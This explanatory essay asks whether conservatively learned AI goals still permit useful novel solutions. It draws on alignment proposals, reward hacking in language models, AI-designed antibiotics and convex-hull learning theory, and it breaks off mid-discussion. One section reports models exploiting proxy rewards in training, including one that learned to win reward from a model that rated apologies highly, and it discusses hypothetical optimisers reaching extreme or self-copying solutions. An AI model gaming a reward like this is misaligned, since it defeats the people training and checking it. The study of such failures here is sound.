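# Whether a conservatively learned goal can still permit useful novel solutions

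## What is a conservatively learned goal, and why might it rule out useful solutions?

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their operators intend, a conservatively learned goal is one that a system learns from examples and interprets narrowly. The operators give the system examples of what they want and what they don't want. Many rules will fit these examples, and the system picks one that allows as little as possible beyond the approved examples. This is meant to make the system safer, since a system that aims only at things much like the approved examples has less room to satisfy the goal in some bizarre way that nobody thought to forbid. But it might also rule out useful solutions, because people want powerful AI systems largely for results that don't exist yet, and those results may not resemble the approved examples.

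Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the proposal in the mid-2010s in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues then made it one of eight research topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, announced that agenda in July 2016. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the institute planned to spend about half of its research time on it.

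### Seven numbers and four rules

In Yudkowsky's first example, someone has a category of whole numbers in mind, and a learner asks whether particular numbers belong to it. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 do, but 4, 14 and 28 don't.

"All odd numbers" is a very simple rule that fits these answers. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits, and it takes slightly longer to state but covers far fewer numbers. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower still. The narrowest option, "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", is a list with no general rule behind it. Yudkowsky defines a conservative concept as one that is simple and also classifies as few things as possible as positive. The two rules that stop at 19 meet that definition, but "all odd numbers" covers too much and the list is not simple.

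Simplicity here depends on what the learner already knows. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* doubted that the rule about primes is simpler than the list, since four numbers are too few to justify adding the definition of a prime.

A learned concept makes a false accept when it admits something that the people who set the goal would reject, and a false reject when it excludes something they would have welcomed. Seven answers aren't enough to tell which category the person had in mind, so we can count the errors from 1 to 100 under two possibilities, all odd numbers and all primes.

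| Rule | Numbers admitted | Of these, not among the examples | False rejects if the person meant odd numbers | False accepts if the person meant primes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 46 | 0 | 26 |
| Odd numbers between 3 and 19 | 9 | 5 | 41 | 2 |
| Primes between 3 and 19 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 0 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0 | 46 | 0 |

Rules further down the table produce fewer false accepts but more false rejects, and they accept fewer new numbers. The conservative rules still accept a few, such as 7, 11 and 17, but all of these lie between numbers the learner has already seen, and neither rule accepts 23.

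The usual reason for tolerating many false rejects is that they do less harm than false accepts. Jessica Taylor gave this reason in a 2016 talk, which appears as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A system with a conservative concept of a sandwich might refuse some good sandwiches, but it would not make the riskier mistake of admitting toxic ones, which could kill someone.

A reader who knows some machine learning may suspect that this is just a classifier with a heavy penalty on false accepts. A commenter on Yudkowsky's entry proposed roughly that, with the learner minimising

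loss = 100(1 − λ) × (false-accept rate) + (1 − λ) × (false-reject rate) + λ × (complexity of the rule),

where λ sets how much simplicity counts. The number example shows what is missing. All four rules classify all seven labelled numbers correctly, so both error rates are zero, and a hundred times zero is still zero. Only the complexity term is left, and it selects "all odd numbers", the least conservative rule of the four. Yudkowsky's own reply to the comparison was that training data may be ambiguous in ways that nobody knows about, so the learner has to stay very close to the approved instances. A penalty on measured errors can't do that by itself. Something in the method has to count how much the rule admits in places where there are no labels at all.

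### Why a simple rule makes a dangerous goal

Learning "all odd numbers" would do little harm if the system only had to sort numbers people gave it, but a system with a goal searches for something that satisfies it. Taylor and colleagues quote the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who points out that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those.

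The classic example is the smiling face. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the subject, suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough system would fill all available space with molecule-sized smiley faces. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* explains why. The goal rewards the number of smiles regardless of their size, and more faces fit if they are smaller, so the best-scoring solution has the smallest faces that physics allows. A system that picked at random among everything its rule called a smile might well choose something ordinary, but a maximiser would always choose this extreme. A conservative concept would exclude it, perhaps by admitting only smiles on actual human heads whose owners feel pleasure.

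Russell's claim needs a qualification. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that extremes are likely when the system maximises some quantity, but less obviously so when it only has to bring that quantity to a plausible value. Capping the goal doesn't guarantee that the system will avoid extremes, though. In another of Arbital's examples, a system must put at least four buckets of water into a cauldron and gains nothing from a fifth. It may still build copies of itself to refill the cauldron repeatedly, because that raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

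A milder form of this problem is common in language models. Developers often train them against a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions earned reward for meeting a written list of grading criteria, while a separate "gold" score on a different set of medical questions tracked real quality. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the model was worse than it had been at step 240. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. Sometimes the faulty concept is easy to identify, as in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), which describes a scoring model that had accidentally learned to rate apologies highly.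 The model in training exploited this until training collapsed. These harms are small and provide little evidence about molecular smiley faces, but they confirm that a rule that works well on ordinary cases can fail once a system starts optimising against it.

### Burritos and screwdrivers

In Yudkowsky's burrito problem, an AI system has to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Its operators show it five burritos and five other things. None of the ten is a poisoned burrito, so the simplest rule that separates them doesn't need to mention poison. If the operators add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and mark it as bad, the system might avoid botulinum but still use ricin. If they add ricin as well, it might use radioactive iodine-131, and so on. A conservative rule stays close to the good examples, and since the five example burritos contain no poison, it should exclude every poison,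 including those nobody listed.

The concept has to cover burritos themselves, not pictures of them, since two burritos that look identical on camera may have different contents. A commenter in the Arbital discussion relays a real case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, in a position that made it look on camera as if it were inside. Adding data on the position of the robot's joints seems to have fixed the problem.

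A rule that allowed only the exact molecular configurations of the first five burritos would be safe but useless. Yudkowsky accepts that the concept must be broad enough to include a sixth burrito that doesn't match any of them molecule for molecule.

Taylor and colleagues make the same point with screwdrivers. They imagine a system that gets detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If it learned the simplest concept, it might make extremely tiny screwdrivers, because those are cheaper and easier to make. If it learned a perfectly minimal concept, it might report that it can't make any, because it would accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers it saw and couldn't copy one to the precision of the scan. A somewhat looser standard, that a new screwdriver be statistically indistinguishable from the old ones, could still prevent it from making any if it had no access to the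 exact shades of paint. The researchers want "a pretty average screwdriver", somewhere between these extremes.

They write that it is not yet clear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, meaning a class whose members have something real in common beyond people's intuitions about them. If they aren't, there may be no single level of caution that suits burritos, screwdrivers and medicines alike, and somebody would have to work out the right boundary again for every domain. Yudkowsky also worries that, under enough optimisation pressure, a system might find a dangerous instance even inside a conservative boundary. He offers conservatism as one component of a safe system among others.

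Even a simple task requires a little novelty. A sixth burrito is made of different molecules from the previous five, though a diner would notice nothing unusual about it.

### Outcome, means and side effects

Yudkowsky extended the idea from what a system produces to how it goes about it. A conservative plan is one whose steps resemble the ways in which such results have come about before, or the steps of plans that people have already approved. A conservative planner would make the burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, and would pass over nanomachines that assemble one. In another of his examples, a system watches human players run around inside a video game and then has to get a box to the far end of a room. It can fly. A conservative plan keeps to the ground, as the players did. Yudkowsky says that the aim isn't to cripple the system: if some other safeguard has a loophole, the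 wild steps that would exploit it are likely to be unfamiliar ones, and so they won't happen automatically. (A system might also flag such a step for a person to check.)

Caution can therefore apply to a task's outcome, means or side effects. The outcome is the result the task asks for. The means are the steps and tools the system uses to achieve it. A side effect is a change that the task did not ask for, caused by the outcome or the means. In Taylor and colleagues' example of a system that builds a house for a homeless family, the finished house is the outcome, the materials and labour are means, and the destruction of nearby houses for their materials is a side effect. They warn against penalising all change, because the family's better life is also a change, and the system might score best by building the house and then keeping the family out.

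Novelty in one of these doesn't imply novelty in the others. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that observers at first took for an operator's mistake. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, quote an explanation from David Silver, one of the program's creators. Players learn from childhood to make this move, a "shoulder hit", on the third or fourth line of the board, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Winning a game of Go was a familiar outcome, but the move was an unusual way to reach it, and a planner that kept to the patterns of human games would probably have rejected it.

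Familiar means can also be bad ones. Yudkowsky's conservative planner, given the goal of producing smiles, might limit itself to "existing drugs like heroin" and not invent new ones. That limit would also rule out every undiscovered medicine.

### A cure that no example shows

Taylor and colleagues give the example of finding a cure for Parkinson's disease, which has none. The operators can show the system examples of people with and without the disease, and of patients who recovered from other illnesses, but not of anyone whom a treatment has cured of Parkinson's.

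A simple concept of success, such as "no tremor and no stiffness", is dangerous because heavy sedation might satisfy it. A conservative concept would exclude the sedated patient, since nobody in the good examples looks like that. Whether it would also exclude a cured patient depends on which features it uses. If it uses only the person's present condition, it would include the cured patient, who walks steadily and thinks clearly like millions of healthy people. It would exclude the same patient if it also used medical history, because nobody in the data is a former Parkinson's patient in good health.

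The means of reaching the goal raise a separate difficulty. A planner that used only existing drugs could succeed only if they were enough to cure the disease, which is unlikely if the disease has resisted the drugs physicians have tried. A strict standard for the outcome would not prevent side effects either, because plans with very different side effects might produce the same cure. Taylor and colleagues contrast a plan that rents computers to search broadly through possible remedies with one that multiplies robotic laboratories and does great damage to the biosphere.

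The argument from sandwiches is weaker here. A false accept can still kill patients if the new drug is toxic. But a false reject now denies the cure to every patient it would have helped, and the error may go unnoticed because nobody sees the treatment the system declined to propose. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected early on that a conservative agent is at a significant disadvantage against one that isn't conservative.

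Ruling out surprising solutions would also remove much of the reason for building such systems. Taylor and colleagues call the capacity to solve problems in surprising ways "a feature, not a bug", and add that it also lets systems find exploits. Dharna and colleagues have since collected 26 accounts of machine-learning systems that surprised their makers, and they conclude that the same optimisation process drives both the breakthroughs and the exploits. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often either happens. But the cases do suggest that unfamiliarity alone can't distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

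How many useful solutions a conservative goal rules out depends on three things. The first is what must be familiar: the outcome, the means, or only certain features of them. The second is how familiar it must be, since exact copies are useless and a loose resemblance may allow the poison again. The third is who decides when the system finds a drug unlike any before it and the examples don't settle whether it is acceptable.

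## In what respects can a useful solution be new?

Whether a solution counts as new depends on how people describe it. A new antibiotic may be a molecule that no chemist has made before, but a patient who takes it and recovers looks much like anyone else who has recovered from an infection. Similarly, AlphaGo's shoulder hit was unusual only as a move. A conservative concept could therefore accept or reject the same solution, depending on which features must resemble those of the examples.

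### Three kinds of novelty in proteins

Protein engineers have to be specific about what they want to be new. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) point out in *Is novelty predictable?* that an engineer may seek novelty in a protein's sequence, structure or properties. The sequence is the order of the amino acids in the protein's chain, and the structure is the shape into which the chain folds. The properties include how brightly the protein glows and how much it speeds up a chemical reaction.

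Someone trying to get around a patent may want only a new sequence, and will be happy if the protein folds and behaves just as the patented one does. Someone who needs a scaffold to hold a working part in place may want a new structure. A new property value, such as a brighter glow than any known protein's, is harder to get because it also requires a new sequence and probably a new structure. A concept based on what proteins do would include the protein that avoids the patent, but it might well exclude the brighter one, whose brightness is outside the range of the examples.

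Novelty also comes in degrees. Fannjiang and Listgarten ask whether a protein is novel if it melts at a temperature one degree higher than before. Their spectrum extends to "radical novelty", such as a protein that catalyses a reaction totally different from those that known proteins catalyse. In 2023 they thought machine learning might already be close to reliable for modest improvements, but that radical novelty was much more elusive.

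The reason is a dilemma at the centre of their article. To find new property values, a search has to consider sequences away from the training data, where a learned model is least trustworthy. Their simplest example of a search starts from one protein, predicts the property for every version with a single mutation, moves to the best one and repeats. Each step can take it further from any measured protein. The search also moves towards the highest predictions, which will often be overestimates. An engineer who trusts the model too far will probably "design rubbish", as they put it.

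Engineers can ease the dilemma a little. They can give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the likely designs, but then the model in effect learns from fewer examples. They can also build in knowledge that didn't come from the training data, such as the fact that a molecule behaves the same way when it is rotated, which can keep the model accurate further from that data. Fannjiang and Listgarten also suggest describing proteins by features that bring the designs closer to the training data, since a protein whose sequence is unlike every example may resemble many of them in other ways. The problem would go away if the model captured the true causes of the property, but they say that nobody has such a model in practice.

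### Antibiotics unlike any known drug

Bacteria have evolved resistance to existing antibiotics, so researchers want molecules that differ from those drugs in structure but still do the same job.

In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested 2,335 approved drugs and natural substances on the bacterium *E. coli* and trained a neural network to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would stop the bacterium from growing. They then applied the network to a library of about 6,000 molecules that companies had developed as possible drugs. Of the 99 highest-scoring molecules that were not in the training data, 51 stopped *E. coli* from growing, compared with only two of the 63 lowest-scoring molecules.

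From the 51 they picked one with low predicted toxicity and little resemblance to the training molecules, and named it halicin. Chemists often measure resemblance by Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the total number of distinct features in the pair. A score of 1 means the molecules have identical lists of features, and 0 means they share none. Halicin scored about 0.37 against its nearest neighbour in the training data and about 0.21 against the nearest antibiotic, metronidazole. It reduced the bacteria below the detectable level in five of six mice with wounds infected by a highly resistant strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii*.

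Researchers had already investigated halicin as a treatment for diabetes, so its novelty lay in its use as an antibiotic rather than in the molecule itself. The review *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* also notes that halicin has a nitro group attached to a small ring, as do the existing antibiotics metronidazole and nitrofurantoin. This shared feature has little effect on a similarity score for the whole molecule, but a chemist looking for that group would see the resemblance.

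Stokes and colleagues went on to require novelty. They searched 107 million molecules for ones with high predicted activity and a similarity below 0.4 to every known antibiotic, and tested 23. Eight of these worked against at least one of five species. They also tried the network on a library very unlike its training data, testing the 200 highest-scoring molecules and the 100 lowest, and none worked. The network may have correctly predicted that this library held few antibiotics, since it gave none of the molecules a score above about 0.37, compared with 0.97 for the best molecules in the earlier library. Even so, they report that the network becomes less accurate as new molecules diverge from the training set.

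By 2025 researchers were designing molecules as well as searching through existing lists. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) targeted the bacteria that cause gonorrhoea and *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and wound infections. They wanted molecules that would stop the bacterium and spare human cells. Networks trained on tests of about 39,000 compounds for each bacterium predicted whether a molecule would stop it, and other networks predicted toxicity to human liver, muscle and lung cells. To find new molecules, the researchers discarded starting fragments with a similarity of 0.5 or more to any of 559 known antibacterial compounds, and they screened the finished designs for similarity too. A rule that accepted only molecules at least that similar to one of those compounds would have rejected every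 fragment they kept.

For gonorrhoea, the researchers chose a promising fragment and had two programs build molecules around it. One program adds, swaps or deletes groups of atoms and keeps the variants that score best. The other is a neural network that has learned to assemble molecules atom by atom. Together they produced about 7.5 million designs, which the researchers filtered to a shortlist of 80. Chemists tried to make 27 of these and succeeded with two. One of them, NG1, stopped the bacteria at half a microgram per millilitre and harmed human cells only at 50 to 256 times that concentration. In mice, it reduced the infection about a thousandfold.

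NG1 appears to kill bacteria in a new way, although nobody had asked for one. It seems to act on LptA, a protein that the bacterium uses to build its outer membrane and that no existing drug targets. The prediction networks had been trained only to predict whether bacteria grew, so the search left the mechanism open.

For *S. aureus*, the researchers also ran the programs without a starting fragment. This produced 29 million designs. They obtained 22 of these, and six worked. The best, DN1, cut a skin infection in mice about tenfold, roughly as well as an antibiotic doctors already use for such infections. The study's main result, seven active compounds out of 24, includes these six and NG1. It excludes 16 other molecules built around a shortened fragment, of which one worked, and only at the highest concentration tested. Including them makes the result eight out of 40. According to MIT's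 *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria*, the nonprofit Phare Bio then began modifying NG1 and DN1 for further testing, so neither was yet ready for patients.

Many of the designs failed because nobody could make them. *SyntheMol-RL* (Swanson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this with a program that assembles molecules only from building blocks that suppliers already sell, using well-tested chemical reactions. The blocks and reactions allow 46 billion different molecules. The program learned which blocks were likely to lead to active, soluble molecules, and two versions of it proposed about 20,000 molecules in total. The researchers filtered out those that contained too much of a known antibiotic's structure and obtained 79 of the rest. Thirteen were potent against *S. aureus*, while none of 44 molecules drawn at random from the 46 billion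 had any effect.

| Search | Molecules designed | Obtained and tested | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues, gonorrhoea, built around a fragment | 7.5 million | 2 | 1 |
| Krishnan and colleagues, *S. aureus*, built around a shortened fragment | 18.3 million | 16 | 1 (weakly) |
| Krishnan and colleagues, *S. aureus*, no starting fragment | 29 million | 22 | 6 |
| Swanson and colleagues, *S. aureus*, built from purchasable blocks | 20,000 | 79 | 13 |

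The two teams set different thresholds for calling a molecule active, so readers can't use the last column to rank their methods. It does show that molecules can differ from known drugs by chemists' usual measures and still do what known drugs do.

When Swanson and colleagues searched the literature by hand, they found that six of their 13 potent molecules overlapped with the salicylanilides, a small class of compounds already known to kill bacteria. All six had passed the automatic filter. One of the other seven, named synthecin, stopped a resistant *S. aureus* infection from growing in the wounds of mice. Synthecin is new as an antibiotic, but other researchers had already described similar compounds that kill insects or mites.

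### New wholes from familiar parts

Most of these searches combine familiar parts into a new whole. The blocks come from a catalogue and the reactions are routine, but nobody has put those blocks together before. One molecule that Stokes and colleagues found has features of two established families of antibiotics, the quinolones and the sulfa drugs, yet its similarity to the closest known antibiotic is only about 0.39.

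A model trained to imitate examples may not produce useful new solutions. Regenwetter, Heyrani Nobari and Ahmed (2021), in *Deep Generative Models in Engineering Design*, call this difficulty "the creativity gap". Generative models are usually meant to mimic their training data, while designers want products with features that existing ones lack. Drug designers have the same problem. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization*, a 2026 review, warns that generative models sometimes just mimic their training set, and that without constraints they often propose molecules that are unstable or impossible to make.

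Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out how one kind of image generator, trained to imitate existing images, produces new ones. Developers add random noise to images and train a diffusion model to adjust each pixel to remove some of that noise. To produce an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies such corrections repeatedly.

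The best possible correction has an exact formula. If x is the current noisy image, the formula is

correction(x) = Σ W(φ | x) × (aφ − x) / (1 − a²).

The sum runs over all the training images φ. The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases, so aφ is a faded copy of a training image. W(φ | x) is the probability that x began as φ before the noise was added. Each training image pulls x towards itself, and it pulls harder when it is a more probable origin of x. As x moves closer to one training image, that image becomes a more probable origin and pulls harder, until x ends up as a copy of it. A model that learned its task perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images, much like the rule that accepted only 3, 5, 13 and 19.

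Real models fall short of the formula, and Kamb and Ganguli traced the originality of simple ones to two limitations. They studied convolutional networks, which calculate each pixel's correction from a small window around it. These networks also apply the same calculation everywhere, so, away from the edges, a pixel's correction doesn't depend on its position in the image. Under these limits the best correction has nearly the same form as before, but W now compares the small window with small patches taken from any position in any training image. Different corners of the picture may therefore settle on patches from different training images. At the end, each pixel has exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings, but the picture as a whole doesn't match any training image.

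Their smallest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white. Every pixel in a finished picture must have the same colour as most of the nine pixels in the three-by-three window centred on it. A single black dot on white fails because eight of the nine pixels in its window are white. Black and white stripes two pixels wide pass because six of the nine pixels in each window match the one in the middle. The number of pictures that pass grows exponentially with the size of the picture, and all of them except the two training images are new.

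To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks and compared the resulting pictures one by one. They used small images of handwritten digits, clothes, faces, and animals and vehicles. The formula involves no training, but they had to measure one thing in the trained networks beforehand, the size of the window, which shrinks as the picture takes shape. For the best-matching network on each set of images, the median agreement (r², where 1 is a perfect match) was between 0.90 and 0.96.

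The match is weaker for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. The median was 0.77 for one such network, still well above the 0.48 for the formula that only copies. Its pictures often looked like a coherent object carved out of the mosaic. Since many image generators use attention, the patch theory explains only part of what they do.

### When good parts make a bad whole

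The networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs, and so did the formula. By the end of the process the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can develop into a trouser leg without information about how many legs are elsewhere. Each patch looks like part of a real pair of trousers, so a concept that checked only patches would falsely accept the picture.

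The number of legs is a fact about the whole picture, so no small window can show how many there are. A larger window would reveal the extra leg but leave fewer ways to fit the patches together. If the window covered the whole picture, the model would be back to copying. Someone who wants safe novelty from familiar parts therefore has to decide how large those parts must be, which depends on how far apart things can be and still affect each other.

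Molecules behave in the same way. NG2, the other molecule the chemists managed to make for gonorrhoea, contains the same fragment as NG1 but had no effect on the bacteria. Krishnan and colleagues also made 74 close variants of NG1. Only eight worked, and they needed at least 32 times the concentration. The fragment seems to matter, but whether the molecule works depends on the rest of its structure.

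Whole drugs can also interfere with each other. Halicin and tetracycline each stop *E. coli* when used alone, but they work less well together, because tetracycline needs a difference in acidity across the bacterium's membrane to get inside, and halicin disrupts that difference. Yet halicin strengthens kanamycin, another antibiotic, which enters by a different route. Stokes and colleagues saw both effects in laboratory cultures, where the worst result was that bacteria survived. In a patient, the same kind of interaction could leave an infection untreated, and other drugs that are safe separately can be toxic together.

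This limits what anyone can conclude from approving the parts. The 46 billion molecules in Swanson and colleagues' search come from about 154,000 building blocks. Chemists could in principle look at every block, but there are roughly 300,000 times as many molecules, and a harmful one may contain no block that looks suspicious by itself. The problem also arises for systems that recombine pieces of recorded behaviour, since two harmless actions can do damage in sequence.

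### Choosing what must look familiar

A conservative concept of an antibiotic should require the drug's effects on the bacterium and the patient to be familiar, but leave the molecule's structure free to vary. More generally, it should require familiarity in the features that make a result good or bad. Requiring it in other features rejects useful solutions and adds little safety, while leaving out a feature that matters allows poisons to count as antibiotics.

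A system can't observe the effects of a drug that doesn't exist yet, so it has to predict them from the drug's structure. The less the structure resembles the training data, the less reliable the prediction, a dilemma that Fannjiang and Listgarten describe. This is true even if the predicted effect is familiar. All 22 designs for *S. aureus* that started without a fragment had high predicted activity, but 16 had no effect. The predictions narrowed 29 million candidates to a number that people could test, and tests on bacteria, human cells and mice showed which ones had the right effect.

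Better features can make the predictions more reliable, provided that they reflect what causes the effect. MIT Jameel Clinic's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* quotes Bartlett, a researcher assembling data on which molecules can get inside bacteria, as saying that a prediction won't be good if the input can't represent "what makes the property happen". The same applies to a learned goal. If the features don't describe what causes the harm, the system can't distinguish a safe drug from a dangerous one, however cautious it is within those features.

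The system also can't learn from the examples alone which features matter. If every good antibiotic in the data has a familiar structure and also cures the patient, the data can't show which of the two matters. The same problem arose with the Parkinson's patient's medical history. A learner could avoid the choice by requiring every feature to be familiar, but it would then reject NG1.

So people have to choose, as they did throughout the antibiotic projects. Stokes and colleagues set the novelty threshold at a similarity of 0.4, and Krishnan and colleagues set it at 0.5 for their fragments. Chemists decided which designs were worth making, and people had to read the literature to recognise the salicylanilides. Somebody also chose liver, muscle and lung cells to represent the human body, which leaves out the heart and kidneys. These decisions need people who understand how the drug works and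 what could go wrong with it, and someone who can speak for the patients, because some of the choices are about what people want.

New drugs can differ in their effect on harmless bacteria. NG1 spared two harmless relatives of the gonorrhoea bacterium that live in the human body, although the filters had not required this. DN1 acts against a broad range of bacteria. Whether a drug should spare a patient's other bacteria, and how much effectiveness to give up for that, are medical judgements that can't be made from the growth data.

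Experts can make such judgements about antibiotics because they have decades of experience with how these drugs fail. For a radically new solution there may be no such experience, so the people choosing the features may not know which ones matter until something goes wrong.

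## How tightly must the boundary fit the examples?

After choosing which features must look familiar, people still have to decide how far a new instance may lie from the examples. In a very cautious method from learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from data, the learner starts with a set of candidate rules and keeps every rule that fits the examples. It then accepts a new instance only if the instance satisfies all the remaining rules.

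If H is the set of allowed rules and S is the set of approved examples, the learner accepts

closure(S) = the intersection of all rules h in H that contain S.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses this closure to study learners that see only good examples. The closure makes no false accepts as long as the true rule is one of the allowed ones. The true rule fits the examples, so it is always among the remaining rules, and it accepts anything that all of them accept.

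In the example with 3, 5, 13 and 19, suppose the allowed rules are "all odd numbers from a to b", for any a and b. The learner then accepts the odd numbers from 3 to 19. If it may also consider "all primes from a to b", it has to drop 9 and 15 because they aren't prime. If it may consider any list of numbers, it keeps only the original four. Allowing more rules therefore makes this learner more cautious, but restricting them increases the risk that the true rule is excluded.

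Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could be defined in this way, as the set of instances that are unambiguously positive. They illustrate unanimity with an old story about a US army neural network built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect brightness. If a learner considered both "tank type" and "brightness", the two rules would disagree about an American tank in sunshine, and the learner would leave it unclassified. If brightness were the only rule it could consider, there would be no disagreement, and it would label the tank Soviet.

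### Boxes, hulls and lists

How much this caution excludes depends on which rules are allowed. Suppose a system chooses doses of two drugs and has three examples of safe treatment: 100 mg of drug A alone, 100 mg of drug B alone, and neither drug. A box is a rule that sets a separate range for each feature. A convex region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and the smallest convex region around a set of examples is their convex hull.

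| Rules allowed | Treatments accepted | 50 mg of each | 100 mg of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Up to 100 mg of each drug | Accepted | Accepted |
| Convex regions | Up to 100 mg in total | Accepted | Rejected |
| Any set | The three examples | Rejected | Rejected |

If the patient can tolerate only 120 mg in total, the box wrongly accepts 100 mg of each drug, while the convex hull is safe. If the two drugs react dangerously at any dose, the hull is unsafe too, and only the list is safe. The closures fail because the true rule isn't a box in the first case and isn't convex in the second. Boxes are especially risky when features interact, because they allow every combination of individually acceptable values.

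In return, a box can be learned from few examples. Suppose the good instances fill a box in d features, and the examples are a random sample of them. Let ε be the largest share of good instances we are willing to miss, and δ the largest acceptable chance of missing more than that. The box has 2d sides, and just inside each one we mark off a strip that holds a share ε/(2d) of the good instances. If at least one example lands in every strip, the fitted box reaches into all of them, so any good instances it misses lie within the strips, which together hold a share of at most ε.

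The chance that m examples all miss a given strip is (1 − ε/2d)^m, which is at most e^(−mε/2d). There are 2d strips, so the chance that the examples miss at least one of them is no more than 2d·e^(−mε/2d). This is at most δ if

m ≥ (2d/ε) × ln(2d/δ).

With ε and δ both at 0.05, that comes to about 351 examples for two features and about 5,348 for 20. Ten times as many features require about 15 times as many examples, and collecting that many is often feasible.

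A box is also convenient because the overlap of two boxes is another box, so the tightest fit is one of the allowed rules. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) gives boxes and polytopes (convex regions with flat sides) as natural examples of rules with this property.

Rules that look simpler than boxes can make a conservative learner reject far more good instances. One such rule draws a straight line across a plane and accepts everything on one side. Many lines leave all the examples on the accepted side, and the only points that every such line accepts are those in the convex hull of the examples. If the good instances lie on a circle, the hull of any sample touches the circle only at the examples themselves, so the learner rejects every new good instance, however many examples it has seen. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee,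 Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) describes the older theorems in this area as largely negative, because they rule out learning even these straight-line rules from good examples alone.

Ben-David and colleagues show that a learner doesn't always need the exact closure. For some sets of rules, it can make a short list of rules that fit the examples, chosen so that only a small share of them accept any given instance outside the closure. The learner then picks one rule from the list at random. This works for sorting instances that arrive independently of the choice, but it is less reassuring for a goal, because a system that pursues the chosen rule searches for instances after the choice and can look for exactly those that the rule wrongly accepts.

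### Almost everything new is outside the hull

The problem with convex hulls gets worse as the number of features grows. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines extrapolation as judging a point outside the convex hull of the training data. It cites a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the earlier ones unless their number exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 dimensions, that is roughly 11 trillion examples.

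Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took three standard image datasets and described each image by 512 features from a trained neural network. They then selected 10, 20 or 30 of those features at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Features used | Handwritten digits (50,000 training images) | CIFAR, small photographs (50,000) | ImageNet, larger photographs (1 million) |
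|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

By the calculation above, a box fitted to 5,348 images in 20 features would very probably contain at least 95% of new images. The hull of a million images contains about a quarter of new ones. The difference comes from the corners of the box, where familiar feature values appear in unfamiliar combinations.

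A hull can need exponentially more examples as the number of dimensions increases, even when the data have a simple underlying structure. Balestriero and colleagues found this with points along a single curve that winds through many dimensions, where one number is enough to fix each point's position. The number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. Choosing a few relevant features, as the antibiotic researchers did, can therefore make a hull usable.

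The test images are ordinary digits, animals and vehicles from the same sources as the training images, and neural networks classify them well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will perform. These results show that a hull in many features is too tight for a conservative goal, since it would reject most ordinary instances, such as the sixth burrito. They don't show that networks can be trusted with radically new images, because *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) finds that CIFAR test images lie not very far outside the hull, at about 27% of its diameter.

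### Is the hull a limit on what models can do?

If AI systems couldn't produce anything valid outside the convex hull of their training data, it would hardly matter whether their goals allowed it. In November 2026, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua argued in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* that large language models have such a limit. They define a task as beyond a model's "novelty horizon" if it requires going outside that hull, requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the data don't capture, or depends on information from after the training data ends.

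The researchers tested this with an electrical experiment, a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write a program that would generate realistic measurements, and compared the program's output with real ones. Real voltage and current readings each contain their own noise, so they never fit Ohm's law exactly. The typical discrepancy was about 0.006 ohms in the real data but about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, practically zero, in the model's data, because the program had treated the law as an exact identity. When the researchers then gave the model the full experimental procedure, all the voltages stayed below 0.3 volts, so the data missed the range in which the diodes have their distinctive effect.

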